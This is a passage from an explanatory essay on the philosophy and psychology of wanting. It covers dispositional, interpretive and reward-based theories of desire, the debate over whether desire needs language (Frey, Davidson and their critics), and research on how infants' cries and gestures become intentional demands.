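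This distinction is sensible but harder to apply to someone who has never been able to move. If her brain prepares movements that her nerves fail to carry out, she seems to be an agent whose actions are blocked. Brain scans of patients who cannot move matter to the argument partly because they can show this kind of preparation.

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau have a theory that explains why the two cases differ. They hold that a desire is a state whose biological function is to produce action, whether or not it can do so at the moment. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, and the paralysed man's want still has the function of getting him to drink. If a weather watcher's ancestors never acted either, none of its states has the function of producing action.

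Another way to defend dispositions is to broaden them. Owens (2014) treats talk of mental states as describing a person's combined dispositions to behave, feel and think. A weather watcher is disposed to feel pleased when the sky clears and to think hopefully about tomorrow. On that account, it could want sunshine and have dispositions, though none would lead to visible behaviour. Ryle's vain man, with his private daydreams, fits this view quite well. The weather watchers are therefore a serious problem only for a theory that requires dispositions to overt action.

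### Wants as patterns

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the best way to understand wants was to look at how people predict one another. In an example from his essay *True Believers* (1981), a woman learns on the telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to buy wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The listener only needs to work out what the husband wants and believes, and assume that he will act sensibly, without knowing anything about his muscles or brain chemistry.

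Dennett argued that a being whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, and that nothing more is needed. On this view, a want that makes no difference to any predictable pattern of behaviour is not a want. The method doesn't require the being to be able to talk. An owl that wants a vole will probably wait where voles run, and the parents of a ten-month-old can predict quite well what the child will do if they leave a biscuit within reach.

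The thirsty super-spartan poses little problem for Dennett's theory. She may pass the well without a glance, but an observer who follows her for long enough could notice that she changes the subject whenever anyone mentions rivers. Supposing that she wants water and is ashamed of it would make her behaviour easier to predict. The paralysed man also fits a pattern if he has a history of behaviour or can still answer questions by blinking. If he can do nothing at all, it is less clear what the theory implies about him. The weather watchers have no behaviour to predict, so the theory gives no ground for attributing wants to them, even if Strawson stipulates that they have them.

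Patterns of behaviour may not settle whether a creature wants something. Putnam's comparison with polio suggests that a person's want for water causes the pattern and is distinct from it. On interpretive theories, by contrast, desires are states of the whole organism, which it has in virtue of how it behaves. There might also be patterns inside a weather watcher. If a scientist could use its hopes on Monday to predict how its brain would respond to rain on Tuesday, the want would help to predict something without affecting any behaviour. It would be rather arbitrary to disregard that pattern only because nobody could see it without instruments. Dennett's argument is therefore much more persuasive against wants that have no effects at all than against wants that have effects only inside the head.

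### Wants as rewards

Timothy Schroeder named his book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) after desire's connections with action, pleasure and reward. Most philosophers had concentrated on action and pleasure. Schroeder argued that the connection with reward is what makes something a desire, and that desires normally, but not necessarily, lead to action and pleasure.

In his theory, a reward is something whose representation in the brain drives a particular kind of learning. Suppose a child turns the handle of a freezer and then tastes ice-cream. Her brain represents the taste, and this representation causes her brain's reward system to release dopamine. The dopamine changes the connections that were active shortly beforehand, which makes her more likely to do or think the same things in similar circumstances. She need not be aware of any of this. To want ice-cream for its own sake is to have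 representations of ice-cream that drive learning in this way. She still has that want between treats, because the arrangement in her brain persists.

Schroeder used neuroscience to choose between reward and pleasure. Carolyn Morillo, who had also studied the brain's reward system, argued that its release of dopamine is pleasure. But rats without a working reward system apparently still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting through that system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these findings as evidence that the reward system is one normal cause of pleasure, as Schroeder's theory requires.

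On Schroeder's theory, the super-spartan wants water if representations of water drive this sort of learning in her, however well she conceals it. The same is true of the paralysed man, provided his injury has spared the reward system. We don't have to decide whether his disposition to act is blocked or absent. Strawson says that the weather watchers have feelings about sunshine, but not that it serves them as a reward. They cannot act, so a reward could not strengthen their actions, but it could still change what they think about or notice. They want sunshine if they learn in this way, but otherwise they have no desires on Schroeder's view, even if sunshine delights them.

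The theory also implies that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. Such a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them or minding the clouds. Many people will find this hard to believe, since we learn the word "desire" in connection with actions and feelings. Schroeder can answer, as Putnam did about polio, that people may recognise something by its usual signs long before they discover what it is, and then find that it can occur without those signs. This answer is fair if one brain system causes all the familiar signs of desire, but it is weaker when applied to beings whose brains work very differently from ours.

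On Schroeder's account, Marie Heurtin wanted the knife if its return rewarded her because she represented it as the return of the knife. If so, the sceptic's explanation, that she learned the cutting sign only because it brought her a reward, would be evidence that she wanted the knife rather than an alternative to it. The same applies to newborns who change their sucking to hear their mothers, if they represent the voice and do not merely respond to a pleasant sound. Even if Heurtin wanted the knife, it would not follow that her sign was a demand.

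### Three ways of being hidden

On all these theories, observers can fail to notice a want. The theories differ on how long a want can remain unexpressed and whether it requires any tendency to act.

A theory that clearly allows a want to be undetectable in principle is much harder to find. Putnam gives a reason to be suspicious of claims that something is undetectable. A standard example of an untestable hypothesis was that everything had doubled in length overnight, but he pointed out that if the speed of light had not doubled too, light would seem to have slowed to half its speed. Strawson does stipulate that the weather watchers' mental lives have no effects that others can observe. But he also takes mental phenomena to be "in the head", where a suitably equipped investigator could presumably look. In a creature unlike us, she might not be able to tell whether the activity she found there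 was pleasure. A theory that bases wanting on feelings therefore leaves open whether a want could be undetectable in principle.

| What wanting consists in | Can a want be unnoticed? | Can it be unexpressed? | Can it be undetectable in principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to act | Yes | Yes, if something blocks or outweighs the disposition | No, if every disposition has a physical basis that an investigator could find |
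| A predictable pattern of behaviour | Yes | For a time, if the want still helps to predict what the being does | No |
| A disposition to feel pleasure and displeasure | Yes | Yes, even for a whole lifetime | Left open |
| Representing something as a reward that drives learning | Yes | Yes, even for a whole lifetime | No, if an investigator could trace what drives the learning |

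## The argument that wanting needs language, 1972 to the present

None of these theories makes language a condition of wanting. Philosophers who think wanting requires language usually argue that wanting requires belief and that belief requires language. A ten-month-old who reaches for a biscuit seems to believe that the biscuit is there and that reaching will get it. If she can't believe anything without a language, she may not want the biscuit at all, and may simply be disposed to reach for biscuits.

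Much of the argument has been about a dog that the American philosopher Norman Malcolm imagined in "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972). The dog chases a neighbour's cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, but the dog does not see this and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought it correct to say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. He denied only that the dog *has the thought* that the cat is there, as a person might if it suddenly struck her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, this distinction answers Descartes, who argued that animals do not think because they never declare their thoughts in speech. If the dog can believe something without having the thought, it would be odd to deny that it wants the cat.

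### Frey's book collector

The philosopher R. G. Frey did deny it. His book *Interests and Rights* (1980) argues against the idea that animals have moral rights. Frey granted that animals need things, but a tractor needs oil, and nobody thinks that gives tractors rights. The interests that matter morally, he thought, belong to beings that want things. He then argued that animals want nothing, and accepted that the argument applies to human infants too:

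1. A being desires something only if it has a belief on which the desire depends.
2. To believe something is to hold a declarative sentence true.
3. A creature without language holds no sentence true.
4. Therefore, a creature without language desires nothing.

Frey's example is a collector of rare books who wants a Gutenberg Bible. The collector wants one only because he believes that his collection lacks one. On Frey's account, this is the belief that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. A cat has no sentences, so it cannot have such a belief.

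Frey's example is well chosen, since nobody could want a Gutenberg Bible without many beliefs about books and printing, but wanting food is different. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich (1979) sets out the everyday theory by which people explain behaviour, and in that theory deprivation is enough to produce some desires. An organism that goes without food comes to want it, and usually wants it more the longer it waits. It does not first have to notice that it lacks food. A ten-month-old with half a biscuit in her mouth wants to go on eating it, so her desire does not depend on believing that she has none. Frey's premise that every desire depends on a belief therefore fails for the desire for food.

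Stich also describes desires that do depend on beliefs. If a dog wants something to eat and believes there is a meaty bone in the next room, it may come to want to go there. Wanting one thing as a means to another generally works like this. Frey's mistake was to treat all wants as if they arose this way.

Frey had an answer for people who say that a dog simply wants its bone. He asked whether the dog is aware of this simple desire. If it is, he thought, it must be conscious of itself and believe that it has the desire, so the desire still involves belief. If it isn't, all its desires are unconscious, and he could not make sense of such a creature. But his argument leaves out the possibility that a dog feels a craving without having any belief about cravings, much as James's dreamer need not dream that he is dreaming.

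Frey could reasonably reply that hunger needs no belief but reaching for a biscuit does, because the child must believe the biscuit is in a particular place. His argument then rests on the premise that all belief is belief in a sentence, which the American philosopher Tom Regan attacked in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). On this premise, believing that the bone is buried consists in holding the sentence "The bone is buried" true. But holding a sentence true seems to involve believing that it is true, and this further belief must consist in holding another sentence true, and so on without end. Frey could stop the regress by saying that holding a sentence true is just being ready to act on it. But if readiness to act is enough, a dog digging in the right part of the garden plausibly believes that the bone is there.

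Regan also pointed to how children learn to talk. A girl learning the word "ball" from her mother has to believe that her mother is talking about the ball and not the carpet. If she could not believe anything until she knew some sentences, it is hard to see how she would ever learn any.

### Davidson's argument from error

Donald Davidson's argument, mainly in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), is harder to dismiss because it does not require anyone to believe in sentences. Like Dennett, Davidson connected having beliefs and desires with being interpretable by others who assume that one is rational. Dennett was willing to interpret an owl this way, but Davidson thought that only a creature with speech qualifies. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, objects that Davidson would surely credit a silent person with beliefs based on what she did, so he needs a separate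 reason for refusing to do the same for animals.

One of his arguments was that beliefs come in networks. Before the dog can believe anything about a cat, it must have many true beliefs about cats, such as that they last from one moment to the next and can move about. Without them, nothing would make its belief one about a cat rather than about a passing cat-like appearance. The same would be true of wants, since it is not clear in what sense the dog wants a cat if it has no idea what a cat is.

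The usual objection is that two people can both believe that a cat is in the tree, even though no two people share all their beliefs about cats. Davidson can reply that a large overlap is enough. But then a dog or an infant may have enough of the necessary beliefs, some of which show in behaviour. *From Thought to Language to Thought* (Rakoczy, 2010) reviews studies of how infants search for hidden objects. From about eight months, they look behind a screen for something that disappeared there. In a harder test, an experimenter hides an object in a small container, then moves that container in and out of two larger ones in turn. Infants of 18 months systematically search all three containers, whereas younger ones tend to try one and give up. Great apes also pass the harder test. Anything that searches like this treats objects as lasting things that must be somewhere. That is a modest network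 of beliefs, but Davidson didn't list the beliefs required, so it is hard to say that the network is too small.

His main argument was about error. Roskies reconstructs it as an argument about all "propositional attitudes", the philosophers' term for states such as believing, hoping and wanting. Applied to wanting, it goes like this:

1. A being that wants anything has beliefs.
2. A being that has beliefs has the concept of belief, and so understands that a belief can be false.
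3. A being that has the concept of belief has a language.
4. Therefore, a being that wants anything has a language.

The connection between wanting and believing is plausible, at least for wants that lead to action. Malcolm's dog runs to the oak because it wants the cat and thinks the cat is up there. Wanting the cat would not by itself explain why the dog runs to that tree.

Davidson held that a creature that could never recognise a mistake has no beliefs. In the lecture notes *Donald Davidson*, Murphy uses the hammer orchid as an example. Its lip resembles a female wasp, and male wasps try to mate with it. Murphy thinks that the wasp does not mistake the flower for a female, because it has no belief to be mistaken about and just does what it does. A man who embraced a similarly deceptive plant, however, could find out what it was and realise that he had been wrong.

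Davidson gave the example of a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. The man is surprised, and Davidson thought that real surprise requires awareness of a contrast between what one believed before and what one believes now. If so, a creature capable of real surprise has the concept of belief.

Davidson thought language matters here because we get the idea of error from other people. Murphy illustrates this with a species of monkey that screams at lions and climbs the nearest tree. In bad light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. A second monkey, which can see both the lion and the first monkey's reaction, sees an example of a mistake. Davidson called this arrangement of two creatures and one object triangulation. A monkey on its own could make the same mistake, but Davidson did not think it could have the idea that it had been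 wrong.

Roskies points out that nothing in triangulation requires language. The two monkeys' screams are signals, but the monkeys have no signs they can combine to say something new. If the story explains where the idea of error comes from, then a creature needs company to acquire that idea, and infants have plenty of company. She adds that a monkey must already see its companion as separate from itself before the companion's reaction can teach it anything about an independent world.

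### Being wrong without the idea of being wrong

Malcolm's dog believed the cat was in the oak when it was in the maple, so the dog was wrong whether or not it had any idea of being wrong. In a 1994 essay, the American philosopher John Searle continued a similar story. The dog sees the cat run into the neighbour's garden, stops barking at the tree and runs after the cat. It has corrected a belief, and Searle saw no reason to think it needed thoughts about its beliefs to do so. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues similarly that an animal can have reasons for acting only if it can make mistakes, but that it can make them without full conceptual abilities.

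This is a more serious problem for Davidson than it may seem, because he needs to show that a believer must have the *concept* of a false belief, not just that a believer can *have* false beliefs. The wasp example does not help him much. The wasp is a doubtful believer because it keeps treating the orchid as a female whatever happens, whereas Searle's dog changes direction when it sees the cat.

Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, describes a well-known test that developmental psychologists use to study when children grasp the concept of belief. In Wimmer and Perner's 1983 version, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to another cupboard. The experimenter then asks the child being tested where Maxi will look. None of the three-year-olds passed reliably, compared with 57% of children between four and six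 and 86% of those between six and nine.

Two-year-olds, however, say things like "I want the green monkey". If having the concept of belief means passing this test, many children have wants and beliefs for years before they have the concept. Some later experiments, which record where infants look, suggest that infants form expectations about other people's beliefs soon after their first birthday. If so, children seem to have the concept with little or no language. Roskies observes that Davidson's argument fails either way, because one of its premises is false.

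Peterson and Siegal reported in 1995 that 65% of a group of deaf children aged between eight and thirteen, who had learned a sign language late, failed a simple false-belief test. Begby doubts that the test measures what it is supposed to, since such children manage everyday activities that plainly require them to understand other people. If the result is sound, and it takes years of conversation to acquire the concept of a false belief, this would support Davidson's claim that the concept depends on language. But a ten-year-old who fails the test can still want her lunch, so it would also be very hard to believe that wanting anything requires that concept.

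Davidson probably meant something less demanding than passing the Maxi test, namely an awareness that things may not be as one takes them to be. This is why he appealed to surprise. Roskies replies with an experiment that Karen Wynn published in 1992. Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. They had apparently expected two toys and noticed that something was wrong.

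Roskies takes this as clear evidence of surprise without language, but Davidson could say that the infants were merely startled. Someone climbing stairs in the dark who steps on a stair that isn't there gets a jolt before he has any thought about what he had believed. Long looks may be the infant equivalent of that jolt. This defence is fair, but it weakens Davidson's argument, which is convincing only if "surprise" means both the jolt and the thought "I was wrong". Infants have the jolt, and Davidson has still not explained why a creature must be capable of the thought before it can believe or want anything.

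José Luis Bermúdez partly agrees with Davidson. In *Thinking without Words* (2003), he argues that a person can think about a thought only if it is in a form they can examine, and that only the sentences of a public language provide such a form. So the concept of belief may well require language. But Bermúdez holds that infants and animals have beliefs and desires, since most believing and wanting does not involve thinking about thoughts.

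### Saying exactly what the dog wants

Even if all these objections succeed, Malcolm's dog raises a different difficulty. In "Rational Animals", Davidson retells the story and supposes that the oak is the oldest tree in sight. It seems senseless to ask whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, but a person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree.

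One can do the same with what the dog wants. The cat may be the neighbour's most expensive possession, but it would be silly to say that the dog wants to catch the neighbour's most expensive possession. "It wants the cat" sounds better, though perhaps it wants the small furry thing, or the thing that ran, or the chase more than the catching. Davidson argued that without speech the evidence will never justify distinctions this fine.

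Stich makes the point with a dog that has watched its master bury a meaty bone. The dog does not know what bones are for or where they come from. It would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear, and a plastic bone with suitably flavoured protein on it would fool the dog. We would hesitate to say that a person this ignorant had beliefs about bones, so it seems wrong to say that the dog believes there is a bone in the garden, or wants one. Stich thought this argument and the case for animal beliefs were both strong, and concluded that whether animals have beliefs is moot.

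Regan replied to Stich that a bone, to the dog, is something with a certain smell and taste that satisfies a certain desire. The dog can want that without knowing any anatomy. The flavoured plastic might satisfy that desire too, in which case we would have learned something about what the dog wanted.

David Armstrong and Bermúdez both think that we can describe a want more exactly by studying which things an animal treats alike and which it tells apart. If a ten-month-old refuses a rice cake and goes on reaching for the biscuit, she does not want just anything crunchy. If she is equally pleased with a biscuit of another shape, she does not want that shape in particular. No such tests will show whether she wants *a biscuit* in the full adult sense, as something made with flour and baked in an oven. Armstrong suggested that we do not claim so much when we describe animals. When we say that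 the dog thinks the cat is in the tree, we pick out the cat and the tree in our own terms and leave open how the dog thinks of them.

A want can be somewhat vague and still be a want. Roskies notes that the argument concludes that thoughts need language because thoughts and sentences both have definite content. That would follow only if nothing but language could have definite content. She also doubts that our own beliefs are always definite, and our wants can be indefinite too. A man who goes to the kitchen wanting "something sweet" may have no answer to whether a date would do, but he still wants something, since a boiled potato would not satisfy him.

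Searle and others took Davidson to be arguing that if we cannot verify what a creature thinks, it does not think. They replied that a creature may think even if we cannot prove what it thinks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Davidson disowned the principle they attributed to him, and used the difficulty of verifying animals' beliefs only to weaken our confidence in how we describe them. On this more modest reading, he has shown that "The baby wants a biscuit" is a less precise description than it sounds.

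Hans-Johann Glock takes a middle position in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), arguing that animals can have simple thoughts. He finds the argument from the concept of belief unconvincing, but thinks the arguments about exact content and networks of belief help to show how far thought depends on language. This approach is sensible because it lets us ask which thoughts and wants a being can have without words, instead of demanding a yes or no.

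### Wanting a thing and wanting something to be the case

Bermúdez distinguishes two sorts of desire. A goal-desire is a desire for a thing, such as a biscuit. A situation-desire is a desire for a state of affairs, such as everyone at the table getting the same number of biscuits. He thinks goal-desires are probably more basic.

The distinction between wanting a thing and wanting something to be the case helps with the worry that wanting requires the ability to form a clause. If wanting a thing is the simpler state, a hungry infant can want milk without representing the situation in which she drinks it.

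Some wants for states of affairs, and not only for things, however, seem possible without the grammar that English uses to report them. The infants who pointed at a window to get someone to open it had at most a few words, and certainly no clauses. They could already see the window, and they wanted it to be open. One might say that they really wanted a thing, such as the breeze or the noise from the street. But they also pointed to where they wanted an adult to put them, which is harder to explain as wanting a thing.

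### Adults who have lost their language

Evidence of a different kind comes from aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, often from a stroke. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson gathered much of it in "Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought", a 2024 article in *Nature*. Some people with severe aphasia can hardly understand or produce a sentence, but can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems, work out what caused something and play chess. The article also reviews brain scans of healthy adults, whose language areas respond very little during such tasks.

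One of these cases bears directly on Davidson's argument. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that a man with severe aphasia, who had lost most of his grammar, passed tests of understanding that another person could have a false belief. He apparently kept the concept of false belief after losing the ability to form sentences about it. The studies tested reasoning rather than wanting, but someone who plays chess presumably wants to win.

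These patients are a problem for Frey, whose position implies that a woman whose stroke has left her unable to understand any sentence no longer wants a drink of water. They are less of a problem for Davidson, who could say that they acquired the idea of error through decades of talking to people and have not forgotten it. Some patients also retain many single words, so a critic could suggest that they can still want things because of the language they have left. The scans make that less likely, although they come from other people.

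These adults with aphasia once had language, so their abilities are good evidence that thought can outlast language, but not that it can come before it. Marie Heurtin's attachment to her pocket knife is better evidence than their chess games on whether a child can want something before she has a language.

### Wants that do need language

Wittgenstein remarked that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not that he will beat it tomorrow. Wanting food and wanting one's employer to pay one next Tuesday differ in a similar way. A dog may wait at the door every Tuesday for the man who walks it, but this shows only that when Tuesday comes, it wants a walk. Nothing it does on Friday could show that it wants a walk next Tuesday rather than Wednesday.

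As with Strawson's weather watchers, a being that has no way to show a want may still have one. A better reason for doubt is that nothing in the dog seems to make its state about Tuesday. Tuesday is a day in a seven-day count that people keep by agreement. To want something for that day, a being has to keep the count or rely on others who do. Rakoczy mentions apes that store tools for later use, so animals without language may well provide for the future, but storing a tool does not pick out a date. Perhaps a person could keep the count with notches on a post instead of names for the days, but the notches would still be a system of signs, though less than a language.

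Wanting to be paid adds a second reason. Pay depends on money, debts and agreements, which exist because people recognise certain rules. A dog can want the banknote in its owner's hand, but only as a piece of paper to chew. Wanting to marry someone, to be released from a promise or to have a Gutenberg Bible for one's collection is similar. Frey's claim that a want depends on beliefs only a language-user could have is very plausible in these cases.

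Language also lets people put together wants they have never had before. Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, holds that many animals have beliefs and wants, and asks what our languages have that animals' signals lack. Vervet monkeys have a different warning cry for each of three kinds of predator, but each cry is a whole message, whereas human sentences have parts that a speaker can rearrange almost without limit. Someone who knows the words "nobody", "lied" and "last year" can want her party to include nobody who lied to her last year. A being without language would need some other way of combining the same elements, and it is hard to think what that would be.

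It is less clear whether language is needed for wants that are abstract but involve no calendar or institution. Melville Ballard, for example, remembered that when he had only home signs, he wanted to know how the world had come into being. But his memory is hardest to trust on details such as exactly what he wanted to know.

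## How infants' cries and reaches become demands, studied from the 1970s

A newborn's cry usually brings somebody, but she can hardly know that it will. A one-year-old may cry at her father and reach towards the biscuits until he passes her one. Between those ages, crying and reaching become demands as well as signals. Psychologists began to study this change closely in the 1970s, often by watching a few babies at home, and they still disagree about how it happens.

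### Crying at somebody

Silvia Bell and Mary Ainsworth (1972) carried out the best-known study of how mothers' responses affect crying. They visited 26 babies and their mothers at home during the babies' first year, and recorded how much each baby cried and how soon the mother responded. Babies whose mothers responded promptly and consistently tended to cry less in later months and to develop more ways of communicating without crying. These results did not fit well with the belief that picking up a crying baby spoils her.

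The belief that answering cries spoils babies fits a simple theory of learning, in which babies do more of whatever adults reward. Jacob Gewirtz and Elizabeth Boyd, who favoured such explanations, argued in 1977 that Bell and Ainsworth's data did not support their conclusion. One problem is that the time a baby cried without a response counted both as crying and towards the measure of the mother's unresponsiveness. Comparing early responses with later crying helps, but some babies may cry a lot all year however their mothers respond, and tire them into responding less.

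Learning from reward might even explain the result. A mother who comes at the first whimper rewards whimpering, while one who gives in after ten minutes rewards ten minutes of screaming. Neither side's account requires the baby to cry in order to fetch her mother. The baby may cry less because she has learned that her mother will come, or because she spends less time hungry. The amount a baby cries is therefore poor evidence about when she begins to direct her cries at someone.

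Gustafson and Green (1991), in *Developmental coordination of cry sounds with visual regard and gestures*, found that by 12 months most infants sometimes directed their crying at their caregiver and combined it with gestures. Most of these infants also still cried without directing it at anyone. Gustafson and Green concluded that crying becomes more varied rather than changing all at once. If so, there is no age at which crying in general becomes intentional, and we can only ask whether a particular cry is intentional.

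A cry can tell a parent a good deal even if the baby isn't directing it at anyone. A father who hears his daughter's stomach rumble learns that she is probably hungry, though her stomach didn't rumble in order to tell him. Crying differs from rumbling in that it probably evolved because it brings adults, which made babies who cried when they were cold or alone more likely to survive. That explains why babies in general cry, but not what a particular baby is trying to do. A newborn can benefit when her father comes without having cried to bring him, just as she benefits from digesting milk without trying to digest it.

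### Carlotta's box, cat and glass of water

Elizabeth Bates, Luigia Camaioni and Virginia Volterra published "The Acquisition of Performatives Prior to Speech" in 1975. They followed three Italian girls, visiting them repeatedly at home. The girls were different ages when the visits began, so together the records covered the period from early infancy to the first words.

The researchers took their terms from the philosopher of language J. L. Austin, who distinguished the words a speaker utters, what she means to do by uttering them, and their effect on the hearer. Casillas and Hilbrink, in *Communicative act development*, illustrate this with a parent who says "here comes the choo-choo!" while feeding a child. The words are about a train, the parent is trying to get the child to eat, and the child may respond by opening her mouth or by laughing and spitting out her carrots.

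Bates and her co-workers proposed that infants acquire these parts in the reverse order. At first an infant's behaviour affects other people without her intending it to. At around ten months she begins to intend some of these effects, and a few months later she begins to use words to produce them.

At nine months, one of the girls, Carlotta, wanted a box her mother was holding. She pulled at her mother's arms and tried to get at the box from several directions, but never looked at her mother's face. At eleven months, she tried to pull a toy cat out of an adult's hand. When she failed, she sat up, looked intently at the adult's face, and then pulled again. At thirteen months, she sat in the corridor outside the kitchen and called to her mother with a sharp sound. When her mother came, Carlotta twisted round towards the kitchen. Her mother carried her in, Carlotta pointed at the sink, and her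 mother gave her a glass of water, which she drank eagerly.

Carlotta seems to have wanted the box at nine months as much as she later wanted the water, but she treated her mother differently. Her mother's arms were in the way of the box, whereas in the corridor Carlotta had nothing to pull on and had to get her mother to act. She made what looks like a demand without words, calling her mother and then directing her first to the kitchen and then to the sink. It is hard to see why she would do that if she wanted only company, even if one could object that her mother supplied much of the meaning, since a thirsty child might drink whatever anyone handed her.

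The researchers were generalising from three children, and later work has added the ages at which such gestures appear. Volterra, Capirci and colleagues report in *From action to spoken and signed language through gesture* (2018) that at eight months children often raise their arms to be picked up, or stretch an arm towards an object while opening and closing the hand. By ten months they may hold out a toy for an adult to look at. By 13 months a child may carry an object across the room and drop it in an adult's lap. Between 12 and 13 months, children begin to point at something while looking at an adult.

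Bates and her colleagues thought that communication of this kind depended on the ability to use tools, which develops at about the same age. A child who has learned to use one thing to get another can use her father to get a biscuit. Conversely, a child who holds up a toy to make her father look is using the toy to get his attention. Tomasello and colleagues call this a theory of pointing as social tool use. Packer, a psychologist who reviewed this approach, thinks Bates was speaking literally when she claimed that language is a tool.

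The comparison with tools helps up to a point. To get a toy lying on a cushion, a child has to pull the cushion towards her, because it will not come if she looks at it and whines. People do come, and if she relies on this, she treats her father quite differently from a cushion, even if she has no idea that he has thoughts.

### Five tests, and what each leaves open

Observers need a way to tell whether Carlotta meant to summon her mother. Donnellan, Bannard and colleagues (2019), in *Infants’ intentionally communicative vocalisations elicit responses from caregivers*, quote the American psychologist Jerome Bruner's 1973 list of signs of intention. Someone who acts intentionally anticipates the outcome, chooses a suitable means, keeps at it, stops on reaching the goal, and tries something else if the first attempt fails. Bates and her co-workers applied ideas like these to infants who could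 not yet speak, and other researchers turned them into tests.

The most common test is whether the child looks back and forth between the object and an adult. If a child reaches for a biscuit on a shelf, glances at her father and then looks back at the biscuit, she seems to connect him with getting it. But babies often look at faces anyway, especially when someone has just spoken, and a frustrated child may look to her father for comfort. Laakso, Poikkeus and colleagues (1999), in *Early intentional communication as a predictor of language development in young toddlers*, caution that not every moment of eye contact during play shows shared understanding. It matters when the child looks, what her face expresses, and whether the look fits what she and the adult are doing.

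Another test is whether the child waits after signalling. A child who fusses, stops and watches her father appears to expect him to respond. But if biscuits have usually arrived a few seconds after she fussed, she might be waiting only for a biscuit, without connecting its arrival with anything her father does.

Persistence is weaker evidence than either of these. A child may keep fussing because she is still upset, and a hungry newborn can cry for an hour. Experiments have also found that five-month-olds make more sounds when an adult who has been responding to them suddenly stops, apparently because they have learned that their sounds usually get a response. But a rat does roughly the same when its lever stops delivering food, pressing harder for a while before giving up.

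Changing the signal after it fails is more impressive, although rats do something like this too, and may bite the lever or paw at the wall when pressing harder doesn't work. A change is better evidence of a demand if it suits what went wrong. If the father has his back turned, it makes sense for the child to get louder. If he is looking at her and holding out a cup, getting louder won't show him that he has the wrong thing, but pointing past the cup might.

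The last test is whether the child stops signalling when she succeeds. Stopping is not enough to show intent, because a newborn also stops crying when she is fed. The evidence is stronger if an older child keeps fussing when her father offers her a banana and stops when he gives her a biscuit. This suggests that she wanted the biscuit in particular, but she might still have been fussing without any thought of her father. Later experimenters have tried to separate the effect of getting the object from the effect of being understood.

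Each of the simpler explanations deals with one kind of behaviour. Suppose a child reaches for the biscuits, looks round at her father, waits, switches from whining to pointing when he picks up the cup, and relaxes when his hand gets to the right tin. A sceptic can explain these separately, by the attraction of faces, a learned expectation, frustration and relief, but then has no single reason why they occur in that order and fit what the father is doing. If the child is asking him for a biscuit, that would explain both.

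The tests are also harder to use than they sound. Donnellan and colleagues point out that babies rarely have to persist when they play at home, because their parents respond so quickly. The tests risk being circular, because an observer must decide what the child wanted before judging whether a signal failed. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on where infants look. But infants can communicate on purpose without looking at anyone, and a deaf-blind child cannot pass a test based on gaze, so her teachers need versions that work by touch.

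### Trying again at lunchtime

A child fastened into a highchair can see food she cannot reach, so she needs help to get it. In *'I beg your pardon?'*, Golinkoff (1986) followed mothers and their preverbal infants over a series of lunches and found that the infants' signals often failed. Sometimes the mother missed the signal. At other times she noticed it but did not understand, and the two of them had to work out what the child meant. In these exchanges, which Golinkoff called negotiations, the infant tried to correct the misunderstanding, sometimes without success.

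Her best-known example is Jordan, a 14-month-old boy. He made noises until his mother turned round, then pointed at the things on the counter. She held up the milk, but he shook his head and kept pointing. She tried several other things, with the same result. When she finally picked up a sponge, Jordan leaned back in his chair and relaxed.

Jordan did most of what the tests require within a minute or so. Thirst and hunger cannot explain what he did, because he turned down the milk and accepted the sponge. A general wish for attention cannot explain it either, because he had his mother's attention from the moment she turned round. He corrected his mother's guesses, which makes it much less likely that she invented the want. He used one conventional sign, the shake of the head, but he had no word for the sponge or for wanting it.

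In 1990, Marilyn Shatz and Anne O'Reilly criticised Golinkoff's claim that such infants were trying to communicate, arguing that the infants might just have been manipulating their listeners. Golinkoff replied three years later, in *When is communication a ‘meeting of minds’?*, that children in their second year sometimes communicate for the sake of being understood. She thought the view that they were only using conversational routines to get things seriously underestimated them.

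Shatz and O'Reilly's objection is about communicative intentions more than demands, because a child who manipulates his mother into handing over a sponge is still making a demand. Jordan may have wanted his mother to understand which thing he meant, or he may have wanted only the sponge and shaken his head because doing so had got rid of unwanted objects before.

Some primatologists classify signals by intention, using a scale that Daniel Dennett introduced. At the first level, an involuntary cry involves no intention to communicate. At the second, an animal signals to change what another animal does, and at the third, it signals to change what the other thinks or attends to. Donnellan and colleagues use this scale but acknowledge that behaviour alone seldom shows which of the two higher levels an infant has reached. They suspect that infants move between these two levels within a single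 play session.

### Looks that are more than coincidence

A baby who spends a fifth of her time looking at her mother and a quarter of it making noises will do both about a twentieth of the time by chance. Earlier researchers had often counted such coincidences as evidence of intention. One study in the 1990s allowed for chance and found that ten-month-olds looked at their mothers while making sounds more often than chance would predict, and younger infants did not. But the study included only eight ten-month-olds, and the result may have depended on two precocious ones.

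Donnellan and colleagues used films of 134 infants aged 11 months playing at home with the parent who mainly looked after them. They coded every sound and gesture in ten minutes of each film, and checked whether the infant looked at the parent's face within a second of it. They then compared how long looks and signals overlapped with the overlap expected by chance.

Infants looked at the parent more often than chance would predict when they gave or showed something, and when they made sounds such as grunts and squeals, but not when they babbled in syllables. Looks accompanied 43% of points with the index finger, which was no more than chance would predict. Only 28 of the infants pointed this way, and infants of this age also point when they are alone. It may also be physically harder to look at one's mother while pointing at something across the room than while holding a toy up to her face.

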